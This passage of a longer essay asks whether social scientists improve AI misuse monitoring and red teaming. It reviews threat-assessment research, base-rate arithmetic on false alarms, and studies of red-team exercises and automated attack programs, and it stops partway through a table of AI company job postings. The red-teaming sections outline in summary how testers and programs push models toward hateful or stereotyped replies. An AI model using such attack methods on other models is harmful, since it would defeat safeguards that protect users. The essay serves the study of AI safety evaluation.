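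A psychology degree also doesn't ensure that someone will use a checklist properly. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson found that professionals don't consistently follow these tools or use them to decide what to do next. They also found too little evidence to say that the tools directly reduce violence, although results were better where agencies trained their staff and gave them clear guidance. Salman and Gill note in *A Survey of Risk and Threat Assessors* that terrorism assessment tools rely heavily on professional judgement, but that few researchers have studied the professionals who use them. A company that hired a forensic psychologist and asked for an overall impression of each user would be relying on the kind of expert judgement with the worst record.

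### What threat assessors ask for

The study closest to premise 4 is *Assessing Threats of Violence*, by Geurts, Granhag and colleagues. They gave three fictional cases to 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 students and 45 members of the public. The professionals had worked in the field for almost 13 years on average. One case closely resembled that of the man with the grudge. Frank, an administrator at a law firm, learns that he may lose his job and calls in sick for three weeks. Then someone leaves a note on the firm's door saying they hate everybody there. The other cases involved a man who had threatened his former girlfriend and a chemistry student furious with a government minister.

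Each participant rated how far 57 facts from the cases raised or lowered the risk of violence. The three groups gave similar answers. They differed on the direction of only two facts, both from the case of the former girlfriend, who had avoided all contact with the man and had changed her phone number and moved. The professionals thought this made violence less likely, while the others thought it made no difference or increased the danger.

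All three groups also gave their highest ratings to the threats themselves. This is somewhat at odds with the profession's distinction between making a threat and posing one, though the people in these cases also showed other worrying signs.

The professionals agreed with each other more than the students or the public did. Of the 51 facts that should have raised or lowered the risk, the professionals were divided on the direction of 3, the students on 8 and the public on 14. This agreement would matter to a monitoring team because users in similar situations would be more likely to get similar treatment. Nobody can say whether the professionals were more accurate, because Frank is fictional and there is no outcome to compare their judgments with.

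The groups differed most when Geurts and colleagues asked what else they would want to know. In Frank's case, the professionals asked for an average of 2.6 pieces of information that matched a published list of key questions, compared with 1.3 for students and 1.6 for the public. The other two cases gave similar results. The list includes whether the person has told anyone about his intentions, whether his actions fit his words, and what changes in his life could make an attack more likely.

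Greater effort by the professionals probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because it should also have led them to ask for more things that weren't on the list, and all the groups asked for about the same number of those. Effort may explain part of it, since the professionals were answering questions about their own work and the researchers paid members of the public 30 cents. A better objection is that the list came from leading threat assessors, so the test partly measured whether professionals remembered what their field had taught them. If so, a company could give ordinary reviewers the list and perhaps get much of the benefit, though Geurts and colleagues didn't test that.

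An AI company can search for a user's older conversations and other accounts, and compare what he said in March with what he said in June, but it can't ask his running group why he stopped coming. The expert's main advantage is therefore smaller when reading chat logs than when working on a police investigation.

### Models compared with experts

Recent studies have compared language models with experts on related tasks, mostly using models that are now old. In Farber (2025), *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, three criminologists, each with at least eight years' experience, rated ten fictional offenders on a five-point scale. The versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini available in September 2024 rated the same offenders on the same scale. The criminologists and the models all followed the general approach of the HCR-20, a widely used list of 20 risk factors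 for violence, but the models did not have its manual.

The models gave an average rating of 3.4 and the criminologists 2.8. The models gave most weight to the offenders' histories, while the criminologists gave more credit for recent improvement. The models' ratings were also closer to one another than the criminologists' were, the same advantage that the professionals had over the public in the study by Geurts and colleagues. Again there were no outcomes to check the ratings against, so either group could have been closer to the truth. If the models overestimated the danger, a monitoring system with the same tendency would produce many false alarms.

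Models don't always err toward caution. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, cite earlier research in which ChatGPT tended to rate suicide risk lower than health professionals did. For their own study, they wrote short case descriptions from the accounts of 180 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or drug or alcohol misuse, and compared the models' ratings with the people's own. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the type of risk with high accuracy and agreed substantially with the participants about its severity, though they did less well on suicide than on the other two. Using the participants' own ratings is a sensible way to avoid treating an expert's opinion as the truth. But the participants were answering questions about their past openly, and someone planning an attack has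 reasons not to be open.

Expert opinion can be an unreliable standard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 for the quality they found easiest to judge and 0.40 for the hardest. The study's two models scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the average of the experts' ratings. Averaging removes each expert's quirks and makes the result easier to agree with, so these scores don't show that the models beat the experts on the hardest quality.

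Simple percentages can also overstate how well a model judges harm. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and a model judged whether a counsellor's replies were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the replies and caught more than 91% of those the experts considered harmful, but its score after correcting for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. If both sets of figures are right, chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the replies, probably because most of them were harmful. In that case, a model that called every reply harmful would also have had fairly high percentages.

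*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports the worst result for the models. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message, and experts had judged how good the replies were. The researchers tried 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality in each of three set-ups, and none got beyond "fair" agreement with the experts. The models agreed with one another on whether a reply was suitable but had almost no agreement with the experts. A company that trusted a unanimous verdict from three models could therefore be badly misled.

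### Putting the expertise into the software

Someone could accept all this and still think that detection depends on how capable the model is. A large model has been trained on more criminology than any criminologist has read, and it will apply the same guide consistently across a million files. On this view, social scientists should write the model's instructions and label its training examples, but the company doesn't need them to review files.

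The research on formulas gives this view some support, since experts have often been better at saying which facts matter than at combining them. The earlier terrorism experiment also gives it some support, since GPT-4o matched two trained people on the warning behaviours once it had a written guide.

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, tested a prompt based on self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. The researchers told the model to list what each person in a conversation said and did, then infer what that person believed and whether anyone was manipulating anyone else. They collected 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a television contest in which people form alliances and betray each other, and asked models to identify 11 kinds of manipulation. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27% when they just asked the question,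 39% when they gave examples and 42% with the new prompt.

The improvement over giving examples is small, and it isn't clear that the theory caused it. Almost any instruction to write down the evidence before reaching a verdict might have helped. Compared with simply asking, the new prompt made GPT-4o right more often when it named a kind of manipulation (31% of the time, up from 20%), but GPT-4o found fewer of the real cases (20%, down from 31%). The prompt's overall score is higher than both figures, which can't happen if the researchers averaged all three in the same way, so small differences between the methods aren't very reliable. Five students supplied the correct answers, and they agreed only moderately.

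In the counterspeech study, by contrast, elaborate prompts didn't consistently help, and larger models did only slightly better. The models in both studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so a current model given a good guide might perform differently. Still, the results show that adding expert knowledge to a prompt doesn't always help, so somebody has to check whether it does.

That checking is a problem for the capability view, because a company can tell whether its software recognises fixation or rehearsal only by comparing its judgments with those of people who can recognise them independently. Those people also have to see real cases regularly, including a sample of the ones the software dismissed, or the guide will go out of date as fraudsters change their methods. Software should probably do most of the reading, as the capability view holds, but a company would still need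 social scientists, though perhaps only a handful, to write guidance, audit the results and take the hardest cases.

### Ten dangerous users in a million

How much a good reviewer can achieve depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000,000 users are planning to harm someone, and a program flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everybody else. The program correctly flags 9 users and wrongly flags about 1,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users is dangerous.

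A reviewer then reads each flagged case and either keeps it for further action or dismisses it. The table compares reviewers with different skills.

| Reviewer | Dangerous users kept | Harmless users kept | Share of kept users who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the program alone) | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Keeps 80% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
| Keeps 80% of true flags and 2% of false ones | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
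| Keeps 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 8.55 | 50 | 15% |
| Keeps 95% of true flags and 2% of false ones | 8.55 | 20 | 30% |

If a reviewer keeps 2% of harmless people's cases instead of 5%, the share of decisions to keep a case that are correct doubles from 13% to 26%. Keeping 95% of dangerous people's cases instead of 80% raises that share only to 15%. In the odds formula, the ordinary reviewer's decision to keep a case has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. The first improvement raises the ratio to 40, while the second raises it only to 19. The 80% can rise by at most a quarter, to 100%, but there is plenty of room to reduce the 5%.

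Expertise is therefore most useful for recognising harmless people. This requires knowing how process servers talk, what thriller writers ask, and how many people say dreadful things about their managers without harming them. An expert who spots the killer everyone else missed, which is what Premise 4 usually brings to mind, would improve the accuracy of the team's decisions less.

The other improvement, keeping 95% of the true flags instead of 80%, lets a reviewer find another 1.35 dangerous users in every million. If each might kill several people, a company could reasonably care more about finding them than about sparing 30 harmless users an unjustified report. No reviewer in the table can catch the tenth dangerous user, because the program never flagged that person.

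Skill matters a great deal, because a poor reviewer can be worse than none. Suppose a reviewer judged flagged users only as well as the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies judged lies, keeping 47% of the true flags and 39% of the false ones. The remaining cases would be about 4 dangerous users and 390 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the users kept would be dangerous. The reviewer would also have dismissed more than half of the dangerous users the program had found.

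The example also assumes independence, meaning that the reviewer judges flagged users as accurately as other users. In practice, the program flags harmless people because they look dangerous, and a reviewer who relies on the same clues will often make the same mistake. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, 200 harmless people would remain and only 3.5% of the kept users would be dangerous. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different knowledge or evidence from the first, which is an argument for a reviewer whose approach differs from the program's rather than one who merely approves its score.

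Structured assessments also take a long time. The shortest time a trained person needed in the terrorism experiment was two and a half hours. At that rate, assessing all 1,009 users flagged in every million would take more than 2,500 hours, over a year's work for one person. A company would have to reserve full assessments for the few dozen cases left after a quicker review, which would need to clear most of the harmless people.

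### What a false alarm costs

In the example, reviewers read the private conversations of about 1,000 harmless people, even if they dismiss every case. Some of these people will have written about an affair, an illness or a crime committed against them. Expertise could make this intrusion worse, because good threat assessors ask for more information. Several of their key questions are about a person's mental health, his past behaviour and what his family and friends think of him. A team that took those questions seriously would read further back and search more widely before clearing anyone.

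The 50 people the ordinary reviewer keeps flagged may lose their accounts or get a visit from the police. People who are ill, angry or writing fiction produce much of the text that looks like preparation for violence, so most of those wrongly flagged will be from these groups.

People with a mental illness have particular reason to worry. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* explains that whether psychiatric patients are more violent than other people depends largely on which patients one means. A diagnosis mentioned in a chat is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself, but specialists may still give it too much weight. Poletiek (2002), in *How psychiatrists and judges assess the dangerousness of persons with mental illness*, found that each profession relied on the kind of information it usually works with. A team of clinicians might read danger into symptoms, and a team of former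 detectives into an old arrest. Having both on the team could help, as long as they don't simply add their suspicions together.

Involving the police risks driving away the people a company most wants to hear from. Somebody who tells a chatbot that he is suicidal and hates his boss may be talking about it for the first time. If he learns that such conversations can lead to a police visit, he may not tell a friend or a program next time, and there will be no warning.

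An angry person is a difficult case because he has done nothing yet. *Reconsidering Early Detection in Countering Radicalization by Local Frontline Professionals* uses a Dutch case to question whether it is fair to press people to change their behaviour because of early signs of radicalisation. The local workers who had to spot those signs were not experts in assessing risk. Better training would address part of that concern, but an expert who intervenes would still be acting against someone who may never commit a crime.

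A novelist who is banned from a chatbot over a murder scene can appeal and explain that the murder is fictional. A stalker can give the same explanation, so the reviewer may not believe it. The novelist may also have lost access to months of drafts, and will probably write the next book more cautiously or with another company's chatbot.

How sure a reviewer needs to be depends on the action. At 13%, there are about seven harmless people for every dangerous one. Asking all eight what they are working on, or refusing to tell them when a car park empties, may be acceptable. Reporting all eight to the police makes sense only if reporting the dangerous one does more than seven times as much good as reporting an innocent person does harm. For the reviewer who keeps only 2% of the false flags, the threshold is slightly less than three times.

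## What changes when red teams and evaluations include other disciplines

A team can do better than its best member if its members notice different things. Premise 5, that mixed teams find more than teams of engineers in tests such as red-team exercises, relies on this idea. A fair trial would give both kinds of team the same model and number of hours, then count the distinct faults each found. Studies of who takes part in red teaming have mostly varied something other than the testers' disciplines.

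### Matching testers to the people a model might insult

The most detailed study is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024 the researchers had 313 people attack an unnamed language model and judge its replies, which produced 8,360 conversations. They wanted to fix two common problems with red teaming. Red teamers left to themselves tend to repeat familiar or easy attacks, so a large exercise can find the same fault many times. People also often disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

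A program randomly filled in a template to create instructions for each conversation, which controlled what the attacks covered. The instructions specified which rule the tester should make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The tester chose a topic before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both. For example, a tester might have to use moderate pressure to get the model to stereotype Black women while posing as someone who wants entertainment.

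The researchers compared the results with two earlier exercises that gave looser instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They took a sample of just under 4,000 conversations from each and sorted them all into 20 topics. By their counts, the three largest topics accounted for 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The random instructions therefore didn't spread the attacks over more topics, but they did direct the attacks to the topics the researchers wanted. Only 7% of STAR's conversations fell into the three topics closest to crime and violence, compared with 45% of Anthropic's, so the study is mainly about hateful and biased replies.

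The design revealed a fault that a looser exercise would probably have missed. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about any one race or gender than another, but it stereotyped women of colour more than white men. The researchers could see this because they had assigned combinations of race and gender at random and collected enough conversations about each. Experimental psychologists learn to design studies this way, but statisticians do too.

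STAR also tested whether people attack a model more effectively when the target is their own group. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two succeeded, even though members might know more of the insults and stereotypes that real bigots use. This part of the study is the closest to premise 5, because it concerns finding faults, and it does not support the premise.

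Identity had more effect on how people judged the replies. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For both rules together, the members' figure was 45%. The paper gives the outsiders' figure as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and 39% fits the separate results much better.

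Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. A team with both kinds of judge would notice more, but its judgements wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, and a monitoring team that flagged more conversations might only add false positives. Group members also have special authority on whether a remark insults them, but nobody has such authority on whether a stranger is planning a fraud.

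The researchers added a step they call arbitration to handle disagreements. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings instead of taking a majority vote. One common dispute was whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule, a problem similar to that of the novelist and the murder scene.

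Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the arbitrators' explanations and thought the arbitrators had weighed both sides carefully. The researchers didn't test whether arbitration made the ratings more accurate or consistent. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was still only 0.50. A monitoring team could easily copy the procedure, and its managers could at least learn from the written reasons why two reviewers disagreed.

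STAR varied the testers' identity. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations about their own fields, but no untrained people judged the same conversations for comparison, so the effect of training is unknown.

### Experts in language and culture

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chose testers by discipline for a red-teaming exercise it ran in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise, which brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies.

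Before the testing, the experts held workshops to decide which prejudices mattered most in each country. The Indian group added caste to the list, and the South Korean group added physical appearance. These additions are probably the experts' clearest contribution, because a team that knew only about prejudice in the United States might not have thought of caste.

The experts then posed as ordinary users and tried to get biased replies from four models, in English and in a regional language. They submitted 2,209 replies, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 (60%) as biased. Questions phrased as compliments, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well. They drew out the "positive" stereotypes that outsiders in STAR were more likely to overlook. A single message was enough in 86% of the accepted cases, though the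 scoring encouraged testers to keep their attacks short.

About 69% of the accepted replies came from prompts in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result. The figure is also a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeeded in each language without the number of attempts in each.

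A month later, IMDA ran an online round with 308 participants. Annotators accepted 1,887 (61%) of their 3,104 submitted replies. The experts had therefore been no more accurate about what counted as bias, but they had found about 25 accepted cases each, compared with six per online participant. This difference may not be due to expertise, because the experts worked together at scheduled sessions, while the online participants could drop in whenever they liked over 12 days, and some of them may have been experts too. No group of engineers did the same task.

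IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) covers a later round with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. That round tested whether AI applications leak data, so it did not repeat the comparison. Neither round dealt with anything close to a man planning an attack. OpenAI used people with defence and policing backgrounds to test GPT-5 on planning violent attacks, but their expertise comes from practical experience rather than social science.

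### Teams with only engineers, and teams nobody listens to

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse the collections of prompts that researchers use to attack models. All 22 had backgrounds in computer science, and none reported working on red teaming with an expert from another discipline. One thought the field "could naturally collaborate with humanities and social science scholars", who might be more sensitive to certain ideas.

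Their training influenced how they saw the task. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, and judged a method by how quickly it found many successful attacks. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen concentrated on single messages. A test made of single messages, however many it contains, can't show whether a model or a monitor would notice a plan developing over several weeks.

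Interviewees who reused an existing collection usually adopted its definition of harm. One concentrated on illegal advice because it seemed the most important and straightforward category. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A lawyer or sociologist might have helped with such questions, but the interviews can't show that the resulting tests would have found more.

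The sample is also weak evidence about the teams inside large AI companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found their interviewees through public datasets. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, one was in high school, and only three worked in industry.

A study from China, in which more of the interviewees worked for companies, suggests that a better team may achieve little if its managers don't want to hear about faults. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, when a serious fault is expensive to fix. In one project, testers broke into a weather forecasting product and paused its sensors. Their managers, who wanted the defending engineers to win, were furious and ordered them to stop. Another tester recalled his boss hinting that a victory for the defenders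 would avoid a lot of trouble.

Some organisations test only for what regulators check. A risk management expert who joined a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. The task gave him little chance to use whatever he knew about how crises develop. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

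Ren and colleagues also describe expert advice that didn't suit the product. Psychologists advised a company building a therapy chatbot to use standard questionnaires. Many users became confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent the questionnaires, and the company had to shorten them. The engineer who told the story said the psychologists didn't understand how the model worked. But the company seems to have lacked evidence about how people react to a chatbot, and collecting such evidence is also social science. One engineer's account is a weak basis for general conclusions, though it fits the 2024 submission by CDT and Data & Society, which suggested that red teams need both subject knowledge and technical skill.

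### Red teaming as a branch of security

The main argument against treating red teaming as a new, interdisciplinary field is that computer security already has a red-teaming practice that works. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether the weakness is in the AI model or in ordinary software, so a team that tests only the model may miss how a real attack would happen.

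They add that security testers have had decades to develop methods that AI red teams lack, such as written rules for what testers may do, structured descriptions of likely attackers, and agreed ways of reporting faults without helping criminals. In a review they cite of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, the cyber papers covered more stages of an attack, but none of them described a team exploiting an AI component.

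This argument still leaves room for social scientists. Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychosocial harms, such as damage to a user's mental health, and chemists or virologists about weapons. Security specialists would remain in charge and bring in outside experts when a particular risk requires them. The advice includes a role for psychologists in protecting users from the model, but not in recognising users who mean harm.

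Security methods also suit some kinds of misuse better than others. Someone who tricks an AI agent into revealing passwords is attacking a system, and a security tester knows how to imitate that attack. A romance fraudster may use a chatbot as its designers intended, to write friendly messages in good English. To imitate the fraudster realistically, a tester needs a crime script or experience of investigating fraud.

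In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue for a broader team from the start. They want technical staff to look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulations, ethicists for conflicts of values, and subject specialists for the model's effects in the world. They point out that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, but companies now mostly use it to look for faults in finished models. They also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, so the two papers disagree more about who should be involved from the start than about methods. Neither paper tests its argument by comparing different kinds of team.

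### Whether programs can replace the testers

The testers' backgrounds may hardly matter if programs now attack models better than people do. A program can try thousands of prompts while a person tries a few dozen, and disturbing replies don't affect it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) adds that judging an output is often easier than producing one, so a program may be able to recognise a successful attack even on a very capable model. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many for human judges to read.

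A high attack success rate can hide a lack of variety. *RedTopic* (2025) tested several automated methods and found that those with higher success rates covered fewer topics. A program that finds one way to get lock-picking instructions may produce a hundred versions of it and never test requests about fraud. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate, because repeated training on a narrow range of outputs can make rare ones disappear.

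*STAR* reports that human testers also repeat themselves, so this problem is not a decisive argument for using them. Better software can also reduce it. The method in *RedTopic* increased the number of distinct topics in which it found weaknesses by 50% over a series of 100 interactions. But a program can only vary its attacks across topics that it can generate or its designers can think of, and the Indian experts' decision to add caste shows that those topics can leave out an important one.

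In the Chinese study, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, calling them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable than the tools they had tried, so their distrust is weak evidence about current automation. One red teamer had already found a good compromise, collecting real examples of false information and having ChatGPT rewrite each one in many ways. Another thought experts from different fields should supply the first examples and principles, which programs could then expand.

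Automation probably outperforms people where the goal is clear and a program can check the result, such as getting a model to reveal a particular secret. None of these studies compares people and programs on the same task and the same model, so we can't tell from them how far the advantage extends. Where people disagree about what counts as harm, somebody has to decide what an automated attacker should look for before its speed is useful.

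### What a test of manipulation measures

That decision determines what every later score means. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful reply. An interviewee in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noted that a model may answer a question about building a bomb with fictional instructions that would never work. If the test counts this as a success, it measures whether the model failed to refuse and is a poor measure of danger. The test then lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what it is named after.

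Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that social scientists have worked on similar problems for over fifty years, because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. They recommend a method with four levels: everything people mean by a concept, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups, but the method works equally well for manipulation of a model.

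Suppose a company wants to know how often users manipulate its chatbot. Broadly, manipulation could include flattery, false claims of authority, guilt, role-play, and building up to a forbidden request through harmless ones. The company has to choose a definition, such as "using deception or social pressure to get the model to do what it is meant to refuse", and then choose signs it can count in a conversation. Cialdini's principles of persuasion could supply some of these, for example an appeal to authority or a small favour that leads to a larger one.

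Next, the company builds its instruments. It could write a guide for human annotators, train a classifier, or do both, and it needs a rule for combining the signs into a score. It can then apply these instruments to a sample of conversations and get a number, such as three manipulative conversations per thousand. A figure from a sample of users who have already broken a rule won't apply to everyone else.

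At each step, the company could end up measuring something other than what it intended. If the signs it looks for are all phrases from known jailbreaks, the score will measure how many users copy prompts from the internet. If it counts every claim of authority, a nurse who truthfully mentions her job will look manipulative. Annotators can also only record whether a user seems deceptive, since they can't check whether the user is lying.

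Wallach and her co-authors list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measure is valid. The table applies each to the manipulation score.

| Kind of validity | Question about the manipulation score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the signs look reasonable to other people? |
| Content | Do the signs cover slow persuasion and false authority, or only well-known jailbreaks? |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other good measures, such as a careful reading by trained people? |
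| Discriminant | Does it stay low for innocent behaviour that looks similar, such as politely asking again? |
| Predictive | Do users with high scores break the rules more often later? |
| Hypothesis | Does the score follow patterns that research would lead us to expect, such as rising after a refusal? |
| Consequential | What happens when the company acts on it? Do honest users stop explaining why they are asking? |

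For a monitoring team, discriminant validity may matter most, because a score that doesn't distinguish persistence from manipulation will mostly flag harmless people. Social scientists could help by thinking of innocent groups the score might flag.

Wallach and colleagues see another advantage in writing down the definition before anyone builds a classifier. A novelist or a fraud victim can criticize a definition written in plain English, but probably can't object to a threshold set in code. Their paper makes a good argument for social science methods, but it doesn't compare tests designed by social scientists with those designed by engineers. Engineers can also learn measurement theory, so a company might improve its tests a great deal by training its current staff.

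### From what a model can do to what people do with it

Even a valid test of a model's replies doesn't show how much those replies help someone cause harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose measuring this in experiments with people. They complain that red-team reports rarely include a baseline, such as what a motivated person could do with an ordinary search engine.

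Their experiment has at least three conditions. Some people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system attempts it alone, and other people attempt it with the AI system's help. The main result is a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

If 5% of people complete the task without AI and 20% complete it with AI, the uplift is 20/5, or 4. If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, the uplift is infinite, which the researchers treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. To see whether people add anything to the AI system, they divide the success rate of people using AI by the higher of the rates for people alone and AI alone. If the system alone succeeds in 16% of attempts, the result is 20/16, or 1.25.

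The ratio can mislead when the starting rates differ. An increase from 1% to 5% gives an uplift of 5 but adds only 4 successful people in every hundred, while an increase from 20% to 80% gives an uplift of 4 and adds 60. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. Relying on that threshold alone could lead researchers to dismiss the second increase, so researchers should report both percentages along with the ratio.

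Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to commit fraud or make a weapon, so they have to use safe substitutes and show that performance on the substitute predicts performance on the real task. Psychologists and other behavioural scientists have long experience designing such experiments, and this part of evaluation may need them more than red teaming does.

Uplift is useful for deciding which of a model's abilities to restrict, but it can be a poor guide to which users to worry about. The man with the grudge could learn when the car park empties by watching it for an afternoon, so the chatbot's answer gives him almost no uplift. A monitoring team that ranked messages by uplift would put his question near the bottom, even though it was the most suspicious of the messages considered earlier.

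To judge how likely a misuse is, Goldstein and Sastry ask whether a system could do it, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way. For a romance scam, a red team could address the first question by testing whether the model will write to victims as an affectionate stranger. An experiment could address the second by comparing the model's messages with a human fraudster's for cost and persuasiveness. Investigators could address the third by looking for fraudsters who use the model.

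Red teaming tests whether a misuse is possible, while trust and safety monitoring, journalists' investigations and databases of past incidents help establish whether it happens. A red team drawn from several disciplines might discover ten new ways for a model to help a fraudster and still be unable to recognise a real fraudster among millions of users. Investigators' findings can help red teams decide what to test next, but investigators mainly see people who failed to hide what they were doing.

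In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues compared the three red-team collections with real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. None of the collections fully overlapped with the flagged conversations, which were most often about advice and recommendations. The users who flagged them weren't necessarily misusing the model, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that success in red teaming carries over to monitoring.

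### Looking for a direct comparison

At least one paper appears to cite direct evidence for mixed teams. In a review of 200 studies, *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) states that "diverse teams produce better mitigation strategies". It describes a study in which engineers working alone often failed to remove bias from a model because they lacked social and cultural context, while work with social scientists led to more meaningful measures of fairness.

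For this claim, Chen and colleagues cite the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, which is a list of security risks that a nonprofit publishes for software developers, not a study of teams. They may have meant to cite something else, and the study they describe may exist, but their reference doesn't support the claim. Even if it did, better measures of fairness would not show that a mixed team catches more fraudsters.

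A limited search found no controlled comparison of monitoring teams with and without social scientists. One may exist in a journal the search didn't cover, and AI companies may have run private trials. For now, premise 5 rests on studies that vary participants' identity more often than their discipline, and that count faults found in a model rather than real users caught misusing it.

A company could run the comparison itself by giving the same old cases to several teams of engineers and several mixed teams, after removing anything that revealed the outcome. Each mixed team would have a social scientist in place of one engineer, since adding a person would add hours. Using several teams of each kind would keep one unusually good reviewer from deciding the result. The company would count how many dangerous users each team kept for further action and how many harmless ones it cleared.

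The main obstacle would be finding enough cases. Suppose the engineers, like the ordinary reviewer in the earlier example, keep 80% of dangerous users and 5% of harmless ones, while the mixed teams keep 95% and 2%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, each kind of team would have to judge about 120 dangerous users and 970 harmless ones to have a 95% chance of detecting each difference. Few companies are likely to have 120 confirmed cases of planned violence. Fraud would be an easier place to start, because it is much more common and victims' reports can sometimes confirm who was guilty.

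## Who AI companies hire to watch for misuse

To run such a trial, a company would first have to know which of its reviewers count as social scientists. According to premise 6, monitoring teams have no social scientists, have too few, or bring them in too late to affect a decision. Most of the public evidence comes from job advertisements, a few biographies and journalism. A job advertisement describes the person a company hoped to find, but the person it hired may have a quite different background.

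### The jobs and the backgrounds they require

Several kinds of staff could affect what happens to the man with the grudge. A policy writer decides what users may not do, including how to distinguish a violent story from a violent plan. Engineers build the tools that flag his messages, and data scientists measure how often those tools are wrong. An enforcement analyst reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do about the account. A threat investigator would probably never see his case, because investigators mostly trace organised groups such as fraud gangs and propagandists.

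Some policy writers specialise in a single kind of weapon. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to hire a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, who would help train Claude. OpenAI had a similar job.

Anthropic asks applicants for its *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role to have a degree in computer science or software engineering, or comparable experience, and at least five years in the profession. It prefers people who have worked on spam, fraud or abuse. The engineer builds systems that pick out suspicious activity and display it on a dashboard for analysts to review. The engineer has a good deal of influence over the analysts' work because analysts seldom judge cases that the dashboard leaves out.

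Anthropic's job listing *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards* describes a role focused on influence operations. Applicants should know Python and SQL, a language for searching databases, and should have tracked "bad actors" on hidden parts of the internet. They should also have experience in "threat actor profiling", which in this profession usually means compiling what is known about a group's identity, tools and methods, rather than criminal psychology.

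Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* role begins with child safety. The analyst reviews flagged content, designs automated enforcement systems, and tells the policy writers where real cases have exposed gaps in the rules. Anthropic wants applicants with experience writing prompts for content review, so part of the job is instructing a language model to do work that people used to do by hand.

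The table compares these jobs with two kinds of enforcement analyst. The pay figure for the evaluations analyst, who tests models before release, comes from Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst* job posting.

| Job at Anthropic | Background wanted | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, Safeguards | Computing degree or comparable experience, 5–10+ years in software | $320,000–$425,000 |
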